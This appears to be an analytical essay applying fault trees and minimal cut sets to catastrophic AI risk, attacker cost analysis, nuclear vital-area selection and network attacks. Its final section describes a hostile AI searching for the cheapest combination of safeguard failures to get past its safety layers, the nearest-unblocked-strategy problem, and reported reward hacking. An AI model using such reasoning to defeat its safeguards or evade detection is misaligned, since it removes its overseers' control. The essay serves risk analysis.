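| It can reach the infrastructure it needs | Partly; companies give AI agents internet access and business software, but people still run most factories, power grids and armies |
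| Nobody can stop it in time | Not established; models from several developers reached outside organisations during tests in 2026, but that falls far short of escaping all control |

Counted separately, these conditions and deployment form a cut set of order five. On present evidence, more than one of the five is missing.

The main disagreement is whether the last two conditions are separate events. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which the ASI acquires computing power, becomes more capable and so becomes harder to stop. If great capability reliably brings access and control, those two conditions are consequences of the first, like the pump that stops when its diesel generator fails. The order then falls to three. If people can limit a very capable system's access, the order stays above three. The paperclip example cannot settle this, because the ASI's success is one of its assumptions.

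Unlike ordinary failures, two of the conditions could arise without anything breaking, because developers are deliberately making their systems more capable and giving them more access.

### Theft or release of one dangerous model

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* divides the misuse of a dangerous model into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The hazard is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The event is the release of such a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Theft or publication, which puts the model beyond the developer's filters and monitoring, comes before the event. For a biological weapon, at least four other conditions must hold:

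- The model gives help that the attackers need and could not get elsewhere.
- Somebody who obtains the model wants to cause mass death.
- The attackers have the materials, equipment and practical skill for the steps that the model cannot perform.
- Public-health measures fail to contain the disease.

Publication is already routine for open-weight models. The first condition is the most uncertain. The paper noted in September 2025 that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. That is weak reassurance a year later, because models have improved and help with a known route might be enough. The third condition still excludes many people who might want to cause such harm. The fourth is plausible for a contagious disease, since COVID-19 spread worldwide despite efforts to contain it.

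Theft or release would therefore be enough only if attackers were ready to act and lacked only the model. It is still more important than a single event in a long cut set would usually be, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread, so the other events have repeated chances to occur. If there is a 1% chance each year after the release that some group uses the model to cause a catastrophe, the probability that this has happened reaches 9.6% after ten years and 26% after thirty.

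### One developer among many

The remaining candidate is a developer who goes ahead with a dangerous project after all the others have decided against it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if everyone has good intentions. In one of its examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

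In their model, N developers can each start a project alone. Its true value to the world is V\*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each developer estimates this value with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, the probability p that one particular developer starts a harmful project is

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

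and the probability P that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V\* is −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error. Each developer then has a 15.9% chance of wrongly going ahead.

| Number of developers | Probability that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
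| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this effect the unilateralist's curse. The average developer's judgement is unbiased, but the most optimistic developer decides what happens.

In a fault tree, an OR gate joins the developers' decisions to proceed. If the project would cause a catastrophe and nobody could stop it, each of these decisions is a minimal cut set of order one, so prevention requires all N developers to hold back. In late 2026, several companies can build leading models, and the developers' frameworks of 2024 and 2025 left release decisions to the companies. The remaining uncertainty is whether any project now within their reach would be catastrophic.

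The effect also depends on the developers' errors being independent. If they all made exactly the same error, the probability would stay at 15.9% however many developers there were. Shared errors therefore reduce this risk, because one mistaken developer is enough to cause the harm. They increase the risk that several safety layers fail together, because in that case harm requires every layer to fail.

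The size of the harm matters too. If V\* is −3 and the errors stay small, the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead is only 0.7%, because nearly everyone can see that the project is a bad idea. But Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that people reach very different estimates of rare disasters, because there is little data and the estimates depend heavily on theoretical models. If the standard deviation of the errors rises to 3, the probability returns to 57.8%.

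Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. Developers could share their evidence before acting, but they can reduce the risk even without communicating. Each can allow for the possibility that its own estimate of the project's value is the most optimistic, and go ahead only if that estimate exceeds a threshold. If the true values of projects and the errors in estimating them are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four.

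With four developers and a threshold of 1, the probability that somebody starts a project worth −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%, while the probability for a project worth +1 falls only from 99.9% to 93.8%. The method requires developers to know roughly how many others could act and to care only about the common good. Companies that expect to profit have another reason to go ahead, so the model may understate the danger from commercial competition.

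*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle and says that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support it. This is a reasonable objection to making conformity a general rule, but a record of harms from which people recovered is poor evidence about an irrecoverable one.

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will look for those side effects. In a fault tree, the trials add a second event to every researcher's cut set. Armstrong expects this protection to be weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he put future AI, though not the AI of that time, in all three groups. The EU and California have since introduced rules for advanced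 AI, but a rule adds an event to the cut set only if it can stop a release that the developer wrongly thinks is safe.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
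- Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Any one of these layers is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. This gives one minimal cut set of order four, compared with order six for Carlsmith's argument and for ASI-PATH. Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the probabilities that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these probabilities is 50%, the probability of destruction is 6.25%.

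| View | Chance that each story succeeds, in the order above | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer's chance of failure and by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success. They put that person's probability of destruction at 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

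This model is compatible with the claim that one more event would be enough to cause a catastrophe. On the moderate optimist's figures, the probability of catastrophe rises to 12.5% if technical barriers have failed, 25% if there is also no ban, and 50% if alignment has failed too, which leaves only oversight. Someone who believes we are already at that last stage can accept that the minimal cut set has an order of four and still think one more failure would be fatal. As of late 2026 there is no worldwide ban, but one could still come, and nobody knows how far AI capabilities will rise, so it is too early to count either technical barriers or a ban as having failed.

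Cappelen and colleagues first present the challenges facing the four stories as structurally independent but later acknowledge some overlap. For example, a conflict between humans and AI over resources would make both alignment and oversight harder. The conditional probabilities can account for this overlap, as in Carlsmith's argument.

The format also fits oversight and bans poorly. Cappelen and colleagues consider survival over several thousand years, so "oversight fails" covers many separate occasions. If oversight had a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal failure each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 years. The single event in their cut set is therefore an OR gate with many inputs. A ban has a similar weakness, since one country that refuses to take part could defeat it.

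A more serious difficulty is that one layer's success can weaken another. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, safety technology prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Without a disaster, nobody bans further development, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. If the technology had failed in 2030, the later catastrophe would have been less likely, and minimal cut sets cannot represent this effect. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should allow accidents, since accidents also do harm and may not lead to a ban.

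### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example scenario, set in 2040, AI-generated misinformation has damaged public debate, household devices have become easy targets for hackers, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

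Under the accumulative hypothesis, no single harm would be enough to cause a catastrophe in a healthy society, so there is no cut set of order one. But once society has become fragile enough, the cyberattack is critical, meaning that this one further event would be enough.

The scenario combines five kinds of harm: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with a loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. If all five must be present, they and the cyberattack form a single minimal cut set of order six. If any three are enough when combined with the cyberattack, there are ten minimal cut sets of order four. Kasirzadeh does not specify which combinations are necessary, and the harms are matters of degree, so any count depends on where an analyst sets the threshold between a healthy society and a fragile one. The harms also reinforce each other, as when surveillance provokes resistance,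 which leads governments to increase surveillance.

The cut sets do make one feature of the account clear, which is that the trigger is replaceable. Suppose that society has a 10% chance of becoming fragile, and that any of twenty independent shocks could then cause the collapse, each with a 10% chance of happening. The probability of collapse is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 0.088

Preventing one of the shocks reduces this only to 0.086, while halving the chance of fragility reduces it to 0.044. Protecting power grids from cyberattacks would accomplish little if a bank failure or an epidemic could trigger the same catastrophe.

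Kasirzadeh draws a similar lesson for policy, recommending central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risks and a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society for accumulative ones. She answers the objection that accumulated harms are too complex to predict by calling for simulations and early-warning signs. Her scenario shows how harms could combine but gives no evidence of how likely this is. The weakest step is the last, from widespread disorder to permanent collapse. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, which explains why a crisis would spread but not why nobody would recover.

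### Actual causes and cut sets

After an accident, people often name one event as its cause. Cut sets list what could cause an accident, whereas the theory of actual causality, developed by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, is used to determine which events caused an outcome that has already happened. Caltais and colleagues apply three versions of this theory, called "original", "updated" and "modified", to fault trees with AND and OR gates.

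Their example is the "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht. People watch an underwater camera online and ring a bell when they see a fish waiting at a lock, so that the operator can open it. The operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays closed if the electricity fails (E), or if both the public (P) and the operator (O) fail to act:

lock stays closed = E + P·O

Under the original and updated definitions, every actual cause in such a tree is a single event, however large the cut sets are. Under the modified definition, a cause is a minimal set of events whose absence would have prevented the failure, so it can contain several events.

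| What went wrong | Causes: original and updated definitions | Causes: modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| P and O | P; O | P; O |
| E, P and O | E; P; O | {E, P}; {E, O} |

The number of events in a cause does not show the order of a cut set. In the first row, a cut set of order two kept the lock closed, but all three definitions give two separate causes of one event each. In the second row, the electricity failure is a single point of failure, but under the modified definition it is only part of a cause. Preventing it would not have opened the lock, since the public and the operator had also failed. (The paper gives {P, O} as a cause in this case, but the lack of electricity would still have kept the lock closed without those two failures.)

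Under the original definition, whether a failure counts as a cause can depend on how the analyst draws the tree. The formula (E + P)·(E + O) has the same minimal cut sets as the first one. If the electricity and the public fail but the operator does not, the public's failure counts as a cause in the second tree but not in the first. Under the updated definition, it is not a cause in either tree, but some other pairs of equivalent trees still give different answers. The modified definition is the only one of the three that always gives the same answer for equivalent trees.

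Caltais and colleagues also prove that if exactly the events of one minimal cut set have happened, each of them is an actual cause under all three definitions. The Three Mile Island accident had a cut set of four events. The stuck relief valve therefore caused the accident, and so did the operators' decision to reduce the emergency cooling, although neither was a single point of failure.

The same would apply if attackers caused a catastrophe by using a stolen AI model to make a biological weapon. Investigators could correctly name the theft as a cause, because the attack would not have happened without it. But to show that the theft was a single point of failure, they would have to show that it would have led to catastrophe even if everything else had gone right.

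## How a deliberate attacker changes the analysis

The probability calculations so far assume that basic events happen by chance. An attacker can instead choose a cut set and cause every event in it. The cut sets are the same in both cases, but the analyst has to compare them differently. When failures are random, every cut set adds to the risk, but an attacker needs only one and will prefer the easiest to bring about.

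### The cheapest cut set

The pumping system that supplies a reactor with water has two minimal cut sets: the valve closes, or both pumps fail. Suppose the three basic events have these probabilities and costs:

| Basic event | Probability of happening by chance | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A: pump 1 fails | 0.0001 | 2 |
| B: pump 2 fails | 0.0001 | 3 |
| C: the valve closes | 0.000001 | 10 |

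We could measure the difficulty of disabling a component in money, time or the number of people needed. The valve might be hard to disable because it is behind a steel door, while the pumps stand in an open yard.

If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.00000001, which is a hundredth of the valve's failure probability. The valve accounts for 99% of the total risk, and an engineer who considered only random failures would improve the valve and leave the pumps alone. But stopping the pumps costs an attacker 5 and closing the valve costs 10, so the attacker stops the pumps.

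The smallest cut set is always the cheapest if every event costs the same, but it may not be if costs differ. A single point of failure is sure to be cheaper than any pair only if the most expensive event costs less than twice as much as the cheapest. Here the most expensive event costs five times as much as the cheapest, so this isn't guaranteed.

Finding more cut sets also affects the two calculations differently. Suppose there are a hundred other pairs of events that could stop the water, each as improbable as the failure of both pumps but costing an attacker 20. Together they would nearly double the random risk, but an attacker would not use them because a cheaper attack is available. One extra pair that costs 4 would make an attack cheaper while hardly changing the random risk.

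Adding up the costs assumes that causing one event does not reduce the cost of causing the next. If both pumps are in the same building, the attacker has to break in only once. If the break-in accounts for 1.5 of each pump's cost, the pair costs 3.5 instead of 5. A shared location therefore helps an attacker much as a shared cause makes random failures coincide.

### One search with different weights

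The MaxSAT search that Barrère and Hankin use for the most probable minimal cut set can also find the cheapest, if each event's weight is its cost instead of minus the logarithm of its probability. Either way, the program chooses the cut set with the lowest total weight:

| Weight | {C} | {A, B} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the natural logarithm of probability | 13.8 | 9.2 + 9.2 = 18.4 | {C} |
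| Cost | 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 | {A, B} |

A third choice is to weight each event by minus the logarithm of the probability that an attempt to cause it succeeds. The cut set with the smallest total weight is then the one an attacker is most likely to complete. An attacker with a limited budget has to consider both cost and the probability of success, so comparing a single sum for each cut set is no longer enough to choose between them.

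Random and deliberate events in the same fault tree may not be independent. In Barrère and Hankin's fire-protection example, one of the seven basic events is a cyberattack that blocks the remote control of the sprinklers, and it has a fixed probability like the others. But blocking the remote control matters only if the automatic trigger has also failed. A sensible attacker would therefore wait for the trigger to fail or cause it to fail, so the probability of both events would be higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

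### Attack trees

An attack tree is a fault tree whose top event is the attacker's goal and whose bottom events are the attacker's actions. The security engineer Bruce Schneier popularized the method in a 1999 article, *Attack Trees*, using the example of opening a safe. Cutting it open costs $10,000, bribing someone for the combination costs $20,000 and picking the lock costs $30,000. Eavesdropping requires both listening to a conversation ($20,000) and getting the owner to say the combination ($40,000).

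The analyst calculates costs from the bottom of the tree up. At an AND gate the attacker must pay for every input, so the costs add up, and eavesdropping comes to $60,000. At an OR gate the attacker picks the cheapest input. The cheapest attack on the safe is to cut it open or, for someone without special equipment, to use the bribe.

An attacker's probability of success is calculated differently from the probability of accidental failure in a fault tree. If three independent faults each have a probability of 0.1, the output of an OR gate occurs with probability 0.271, because any one of them is enough to cause it. An attacker who can try only one of three actions, each with a 0.1 probability of success, succeeds with probability 0.1.

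Working gate by gate fails, as it does for probabilities, when the same event appears in several places. The more complicated tree for the pumping system had the formula (A + B + C) · (C + A·B). The cheapest way to satisfy the left bracket is A, at a cost of 2, and the cheapest for the right is A·B, at 5. Adding them gives 7, but the true cost is 5, because an attacker who has stopped pump 1 does not have to stop it again. The mistake makes the system look harder to attack than it is. Reducing the tree to its minimal cut sets first avoids this, although finding the cheapest set in a large tree with shared events is at least as hard as finding the smallest.

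### Target sets and vital areas in nuclear security

Nuclear security analysts use cut sets to decide which parts of a plant to guard. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, they applied fault trees to sabotage at every US nuclear power plant, according to *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008). Earlier guidance had treated nearly all safety equipment as vital. The analysts found from the fault trees that a plant could protect less equipment and still prevent every sabotage scenario in the model.

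The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a similar method to governments and plant operators. In the IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), the main steps are:

1. Analysts list the initiating events that attackers could cause. They start from the plant's safety studies and add events that those studies left out as too unlikely. For example, all the redundant parts of a safety system would almost never fail together by chance, but one explosion could destroy them.
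2. They draw a fault tree that combines each initiating event with the loss of the systems meant to deal with it. Much of this tree can come from the plant's PRA.
3. They replace each event with the area of the plant from which an attacker could cause it.
4. They reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, which are now combinations of areas that an attacker would have to enter.
5. They choose areas to protect so that every combination contains at least one of them.

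Varnado and Whitehead call the combinations in step 4 "target sets". Training slides from BRIN, Indonesia's research agency, instead use the term for combinations of equipment and operator actions. Either way, a target set is a minimal cut set for sabotage. The areas chosen in step 5 are "vital areas", and together they form a path set, because the attack cannot succeed if no attacker enters any of them.

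The IAEA works through an imaginary plant with two initiating events. Each has its own safety system, made up of several "trains", or separate lines of equipment. Counting components, the plant has twelve minimal cut sets, all of order three: an initiating event and two component failures. But some components share a room. Replacing the events with their locations gives

L2·L8 + L3·L5·L9 + L3·L6·L9

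An attacker can succeed by entering only two areas, L2 and L8, because L2 contains parts of both trains of one safety system. Combining the components by location reduces the number of cut sets from twelve to three and the lowest cut-set order from three to two.

There are six minimal sets of areas to protect: {L2, L3}, {L2, L9}, {L3, L8}, {L8, L9}, {L2, L5, L6} and {L5, L6, L8}. (The IAEA's printed formula repeats the last set and omits {L2, L5, L6}.) The plant has seven relevant areas, so protecting only L2 and L3 leaves five outside the vital areas. The operator chooses among the six sets based on cost, how well guards could defend the areas, and the effect on safety and daily work.

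Protecting one area in every target set leaves little redundancy. If the plant guards only L2 and L3, attackers can still cause both initiating events and disable every train that depends on the other areas, leaving each safety system with one train. If each remaining train randomly fails one time in 100, about 2% of such attacks end in a release of radioactive material. Varnado and Whitehead state that analysts need not assume a random failure at the same time as an attack, although the single-failure criterion would require them to assume one.

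In other respects the analysis is more pessimistic than a safety study. Both guides assume that the attackers have cut off the plant's outside power, since they can do so in many ways without entering the site. If a cut set consists of losing outside power and losing the emergency generators, the attackers then only have to disable the generators. Varnado and Whitehead also do not let analysts leave out a set of cables on the grounds that attackers might not recognise them. This fits the US rule on the threats that plants must withstand, which, according to FindLaw, describes well-trained attackers who know enough to identify specific equipment.

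### Spending against chance and against strategy

A deliberate attacker also changes how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared protection against chance and against an attacker in *Nature plays with dice*. A defender facing chance should concentrate the money on the sites where it reduces expected damage most, while one facing an attacker should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

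Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the formulas. Let bᵢ be the damage from a strike on site i without any protection, xᵢ the amount spent there and aᵢ the damage that each unit of spending prevents. The remaining damage is bᵢ − aᵢxᵢ, or zero if that is negative. If chance strikes site i with probability πᵢ, the defender minimises the average:

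π₁·(b₁ − a₁x₁) + π₂·(b₂ − a₂x₂) + …

Against an attacker, the defender minimises the largest of the remaining damages.

Suppose a strike would do 100, 80 and 60 units of damage at three sites, and a random strike would hit them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Each unit of a budget of 60 prevents one unit of damage.

| How the defender spends the budget | Amounts at the three sites | Average damage from chance | Damage from an attack on the worst site |
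|---|---|---|---|
| Best against chance | 0, 0, 60 | 44 | 100 |
| Best against an attacker | 40, 20, 0 | 60 | 60 |
| In proportion to possible damage | 25, 20, 15 | 55.5 | 75 |

The best plan against chance events protects the third site completely, because such events hit it most often. An attacker would then choose the first site. The best plan against an attacker spends nothing on the third site and protects the other two just enough to make all three equally attractive targets.

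In the 2012 model, the attacker does not see the defences before choosing a target. The limit of 60 would still hold if the attacker did see them, because no strike at any site would do more damage.

A defender with one type of resource never has to move it when the budget grows, but a defender with two types may have to. In one example from Golany and colleagues, the only unit of one resource starts at the site with the greater possible damage. When the defender acquires two units of another resource, the best plan puts both of them there and moves the original unit to the other site. This reduces the worst damage to 0.4, compared with 0.68 at best if the original unit stays where it is.

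The model assumes that damage falls linearly as spending rises, and that the attacker values each site exactly as the defender does. An attacker who cares more about publicity than damage might choose a site that looks unattractive in the table.

### Why multiplying threat by vulnerability can mislead

Many security agencies have ranked targets by multiplying the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised this formula and a framework based on it that the US Department of Homeland Security used. He objected, among other things, that the formula leaves out correlations between the three quantities.

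Suppose a port has guards in winter but not in summer. In summer, the chance of an attack is 0.2, and an attack would succeed with probability 0.8. In winter, both probabilities are zero. A successful attack would cause damage of 100. Over the two seasons, the threat averages 0.1 and the vulnerability averages 0.4, so the formula gives a risk of 4 per season. The true average is 8, because the attackers come when the port is unguarded. A power station with a constant threat of 0.1, a constant vulnerability of 0.6 and the same possible damage has a risk of 6, so the formula wrongly ranks it above the port.

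The threat also depends on what the defender does. If the defender protects the target with the highest score, attackers may move to another, making the scores that justified the spending out of date. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, extend the criticism to PRA, arguing that attackers, unlike floods and faulty relays, research their options before deciding what to do.

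Cox's two-level alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is for the defender to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose the defence with the best outcome. Suppose the defender of the pumping system can add 6 to the cost of an attack, divided in any way between the pumps and the valve. Adding all 6 to the valve leaves the pumps at 5. Adding all 6 to the pumps raises them to 11, so the attacker switches to the valve at 10. Adding 5.5 to the pumps and 0.5 to the valve makes both cost 10.5 to attack, the best the defender can do.

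Supporters of the product formula have rightly objected that small examples do not show that the alternatives would work for a whole country's infrastructure. But one counterexample is enough to show that the formula's rankings are unreliable. The stronger defence of the formula is that a two-level model needs estimates of attackers' goals and resources, which may be no better than the threat estimates they replace.

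### Random failure and attack in networks

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási measured how much difference an attacker's choice can make. They compared removing nodes from a network at random with removing the most connected nodes first. They used two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Most nodes in the first kind had a similar number of links, while in the second, called scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a small number of hubs had very many.

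The main measure was the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, removing a random 5% of the nodes left this average unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the network without hubs, the choice of nodes made little difference.

They found the same pattern in real networks:

| Network | Random removal | Removal of the most connected nodes |
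|---|---|---|
| Internet (6,209 nodes, each a separately run network) | Path length unchanged after the loss of 2.5% | Path length more than tripled after the loss of 2.5%; the network broke up at about 3% |
| Sample of the web (325,729 pages) | Path length almost constant; most pages stayed connected at high rates of loss | The sample broke up at about 6.7% |

The hubs form cut sets that are small for a network of this size but very unlikely to fail together by chance. If 5% of the nodes fail at random, the probability that five particular hubs all fail is about three in ten million, but an attacker with a map of the network can find those five immediately.

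The figure that Albert and colleagues give for the network without hubs looks too low. They write that it breaks up after losing about 28% of its nodes, even at random. According to the standard theory of random networks, a network with an average of four links per node holds together until the surviving nodes average one link each, which happens after the loss of 75%. The 28% figure therefore exaggerates how easily random failures break up such a network, but it does not affect the results for hubs. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, found the same contrast between random failures and attacks with a different measure.

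The experiments also assume that every node is equally easy to remove. Operators have good reason to protect hubs better than minor nodes, so the smallest set of nodes that breaks up a real network may not be the easiest to remove. The experiments don't account for engineers who repair nodes or add links during an attack.

### Limits of the cheapest-cut-set calculation

Analysts need separate costs for each type of attacker. An employee with a key, for example, might close the valve at a cost of 1, which would make the valve a better target than the pumps. The IAEA recommends first listing every act that could cause a serious release, whoever might commit it, and then removing those beyond the abilities of the attackers that a country expects. The original list is still valid if the threat changes.

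Attackers may also know less than the analyst. Someone who does not realise that one pump is enough to keep the system working might stop pump 1, leave pump 2 running and achieve nothing. Assuming a fully informed attacker is usually cautious, because no attacker can find an easier cut set than the easiest one in the fault tree, provided the tree is complete. But attackers who study a plant for months may find a combination that its analysts missed, as the Reactor Safety Study missed the cable fire.

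The chance of getting caught makes the order of a cut set matter again. Suppose guards have the same chance of stopping the attackers at each event, and the attackers can keep trying but pay the full cost of every attempt. If that chance is 20%, the average total cost of succeeding is 7.8 through the pumps and 12.5 through the valve. Above 50%, the valve becomes cheaper because the guards have only one opportunity to stop the attackers. Attackers who have one attempt and care only about success would choose the valve whenever the chance of being stopped is above zero.

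Unlike the money an attack costs, the time it takes depends on whether teams work in parallel. If guards arrive eight minutes after an alarm and each pump takes five minutes to disable, two teams working at once can disable both pumps in time, but one team would need ten minutes. With two teams, the time at an AND gate is the longest of its input times instead of their sum. This is one reason it matters that the US rule covers several groups entering a plant at different points.

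Attackers may respond to a defence by choosing another target or by giving up. If the cost of stopping the pumps rises from 5 to 10 or more, an attacker can still target the valve for 10, but groups that can afford 5 and not 10 are ruled out. If one hostile group in ten can afford 5 and one in a hundred can afford 10, the number of groups able to attack falls by nine tenths. The risk of an attack therefore still depends on the probability that somebody is willing and able to pay for the cheapest cut set.

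A plant needs both calculations because better guards at the pumps would not reduce the random risk, 99% of which comes from the valve, and a more reliable valve would not deter an attack on the pumps. Measures against sabotage and measures against random failure can also conflict. Locked doors and checkpoints slow down saboteurs, but also operators who have to reach equipment in an emergency. The IAEA warns that designating too many vital areas could make a plant less safe.

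## Whether a hostile AI makes random-failure probabilities misleading

Nuclear security analysts mostly plan for attackers who have to get into a plant. An AI system whose goals conflicted with its operators' would start inside the safety layers, which would exist to contain it. If it could look for the easiest combination of failures to cause, as a saboteur does, the probability of those failures coinciding by chance would be a poor guide to the danger.

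### The argument from search

Yudkowsky treats AI safety as a problem much like computer security. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he contrasts people who add a defence against each attack they can imagine with people who try to make a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible. Applied to safety layers, the argument has four steps:

1. The system has a goal that its safeguards obstruct, so it gains by getting past them.
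2. It is capable enough to work out what the safeguards are and how each could fail.
3. It compares the combinations of failures that would work and picks the easiest, which is the cheapest cut set.
4. It causes every failure in that combination, so the layers fail together.

The alignment techniques that Dung and Mai compare fail together when they share a weakness. In the hostile-AI argument, safety layers can fail together even without a shared weakness, because the AI searches for a way past all of them.

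Suppose three independent safety layers each miss 1% of dangerous actions. An action picked at random gets past all three once in a million times. But if the system can choose among a million such actions and tell in advance which would work, the probability that it has at least one way through is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63

With ten million actions to choose from, the probability is 0.99995. The layers are as reliable as before and still independent.

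The result depends on the AI knowing in advance which actions will get past the safeguards. A hostile AI without that knowledge is much less dangerous. Suppose it has to try actions one at a time, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting someone who shuts it down. Its chance of getting through before it is shut down is only about one in 10,000, however many attempts it makes.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

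Developers could block each dangerous route as they notice it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* sets out Yudkowsky's objection to this, using an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the prohibited list. It then starts researching a new drug not on the list. After further fixes, it plans to pay people to administer the heroin. The AI's goal never changes, so each time it moves to the closest option that the penalties do not cover.

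Arbital gives three conditions for this problem:

- The system chooses actions for their consequences, or carries out some similar search.
- The domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the close alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check that no other square works like the centre. Nobody can do the same for every chemical that resembles heroin.
- The designers cannot define exactly what they want. A chess program needs no endless series of fixes, because the rules define a win.

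A penalty of this kind removes one cut set. If failures are random and that cut set carries 80% of the risk, removing it leaves 20%. But if a capable system is searching for a way to cause the catastrophe, the risk may hardly fall as long as a similar cut set remains.

A commenter on the entry replies that sensible researchers would not build a system that maximises an explicit goal subject to a list of exceptions, because the design would be unworkable for many other reasons. The answer in the discussion is that advanced systems, whatever their design, will probably search for the best option in a complicated domain.

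Experience with current models partly supports that answer. Developers train them with rewards and then correct "reward hacks", which are ways to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the hacks have grown more complex as models have become more capable. The problem therefore recurs, although this does not prove that a new route will always exist.

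### What stays a matter of probability

Even if a hostile system chooses which safeguards fail, it is uncertain whether the system is hostile, whether it knows its safeguards and whether anyone detects it in time. Let

- r be the probability that a system that is not hostile causes a catastrophe through chance failures,
- h be the probability that the system is hostile,
- k be the probability that a hostile system knows its safeguards well enough to find a way through, and
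- d be the probability that people detect and stop it, given that it has found one.

If a hostile system that does not know its safeguards always fails, its chance of success, s, is k · (1 − d). The total risk is then a random part plus a hostile part:

P(catastrophe) = (1 − h) · r + h · s

Fault trees and failure rates can supply r, but multiplying those rates does not give s, because a filter's record on ordinary inputs does not show how it performs on inputs chosen to defeat it.

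The table applies the formula to two imaginary systems. One is highly capable and has three independent safety layers that each fail one time in 100. The other is much less capable and has weak safeguards.

| | Capable system, reliable safeguards | Limited system, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| r: catastrophe through chance failures | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| h: system is hostile | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| k: it finds a way through | 0.5 | 0.05 |
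| d: people stop it | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| s: success if hostile | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Random part of the risk | 0.00000099 | 0.0099 |
| Hostile part of the risk | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

For the capable system, the hostile part is about a thousand times the random part. Making each layer ten times as reliable against chance failures would divide r by a thousand but leave the total almost unchanged, whereas raising the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the total. For the limited system, the random part is about 200 times the hostile part, so ordinary reliability engineering is the right approach.

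The hostile part is larger when h is greater than r/(r + s). That threshold is about one in 100,000 for the capable system and two in three for the limited one. Hostility becomes the main danger at a lower probability when a system's safeguards work better against random failures. Someone who puts h at one in a million could still rely mainly on random-failure probabilities for both systems. The dispute is therefore largely about the value of h, which failure-rate tables don't include.

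Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail. They add that existing cyber risk frameworks were designed for human attackers and do not treat an AI system as a possible attacker in its own right.

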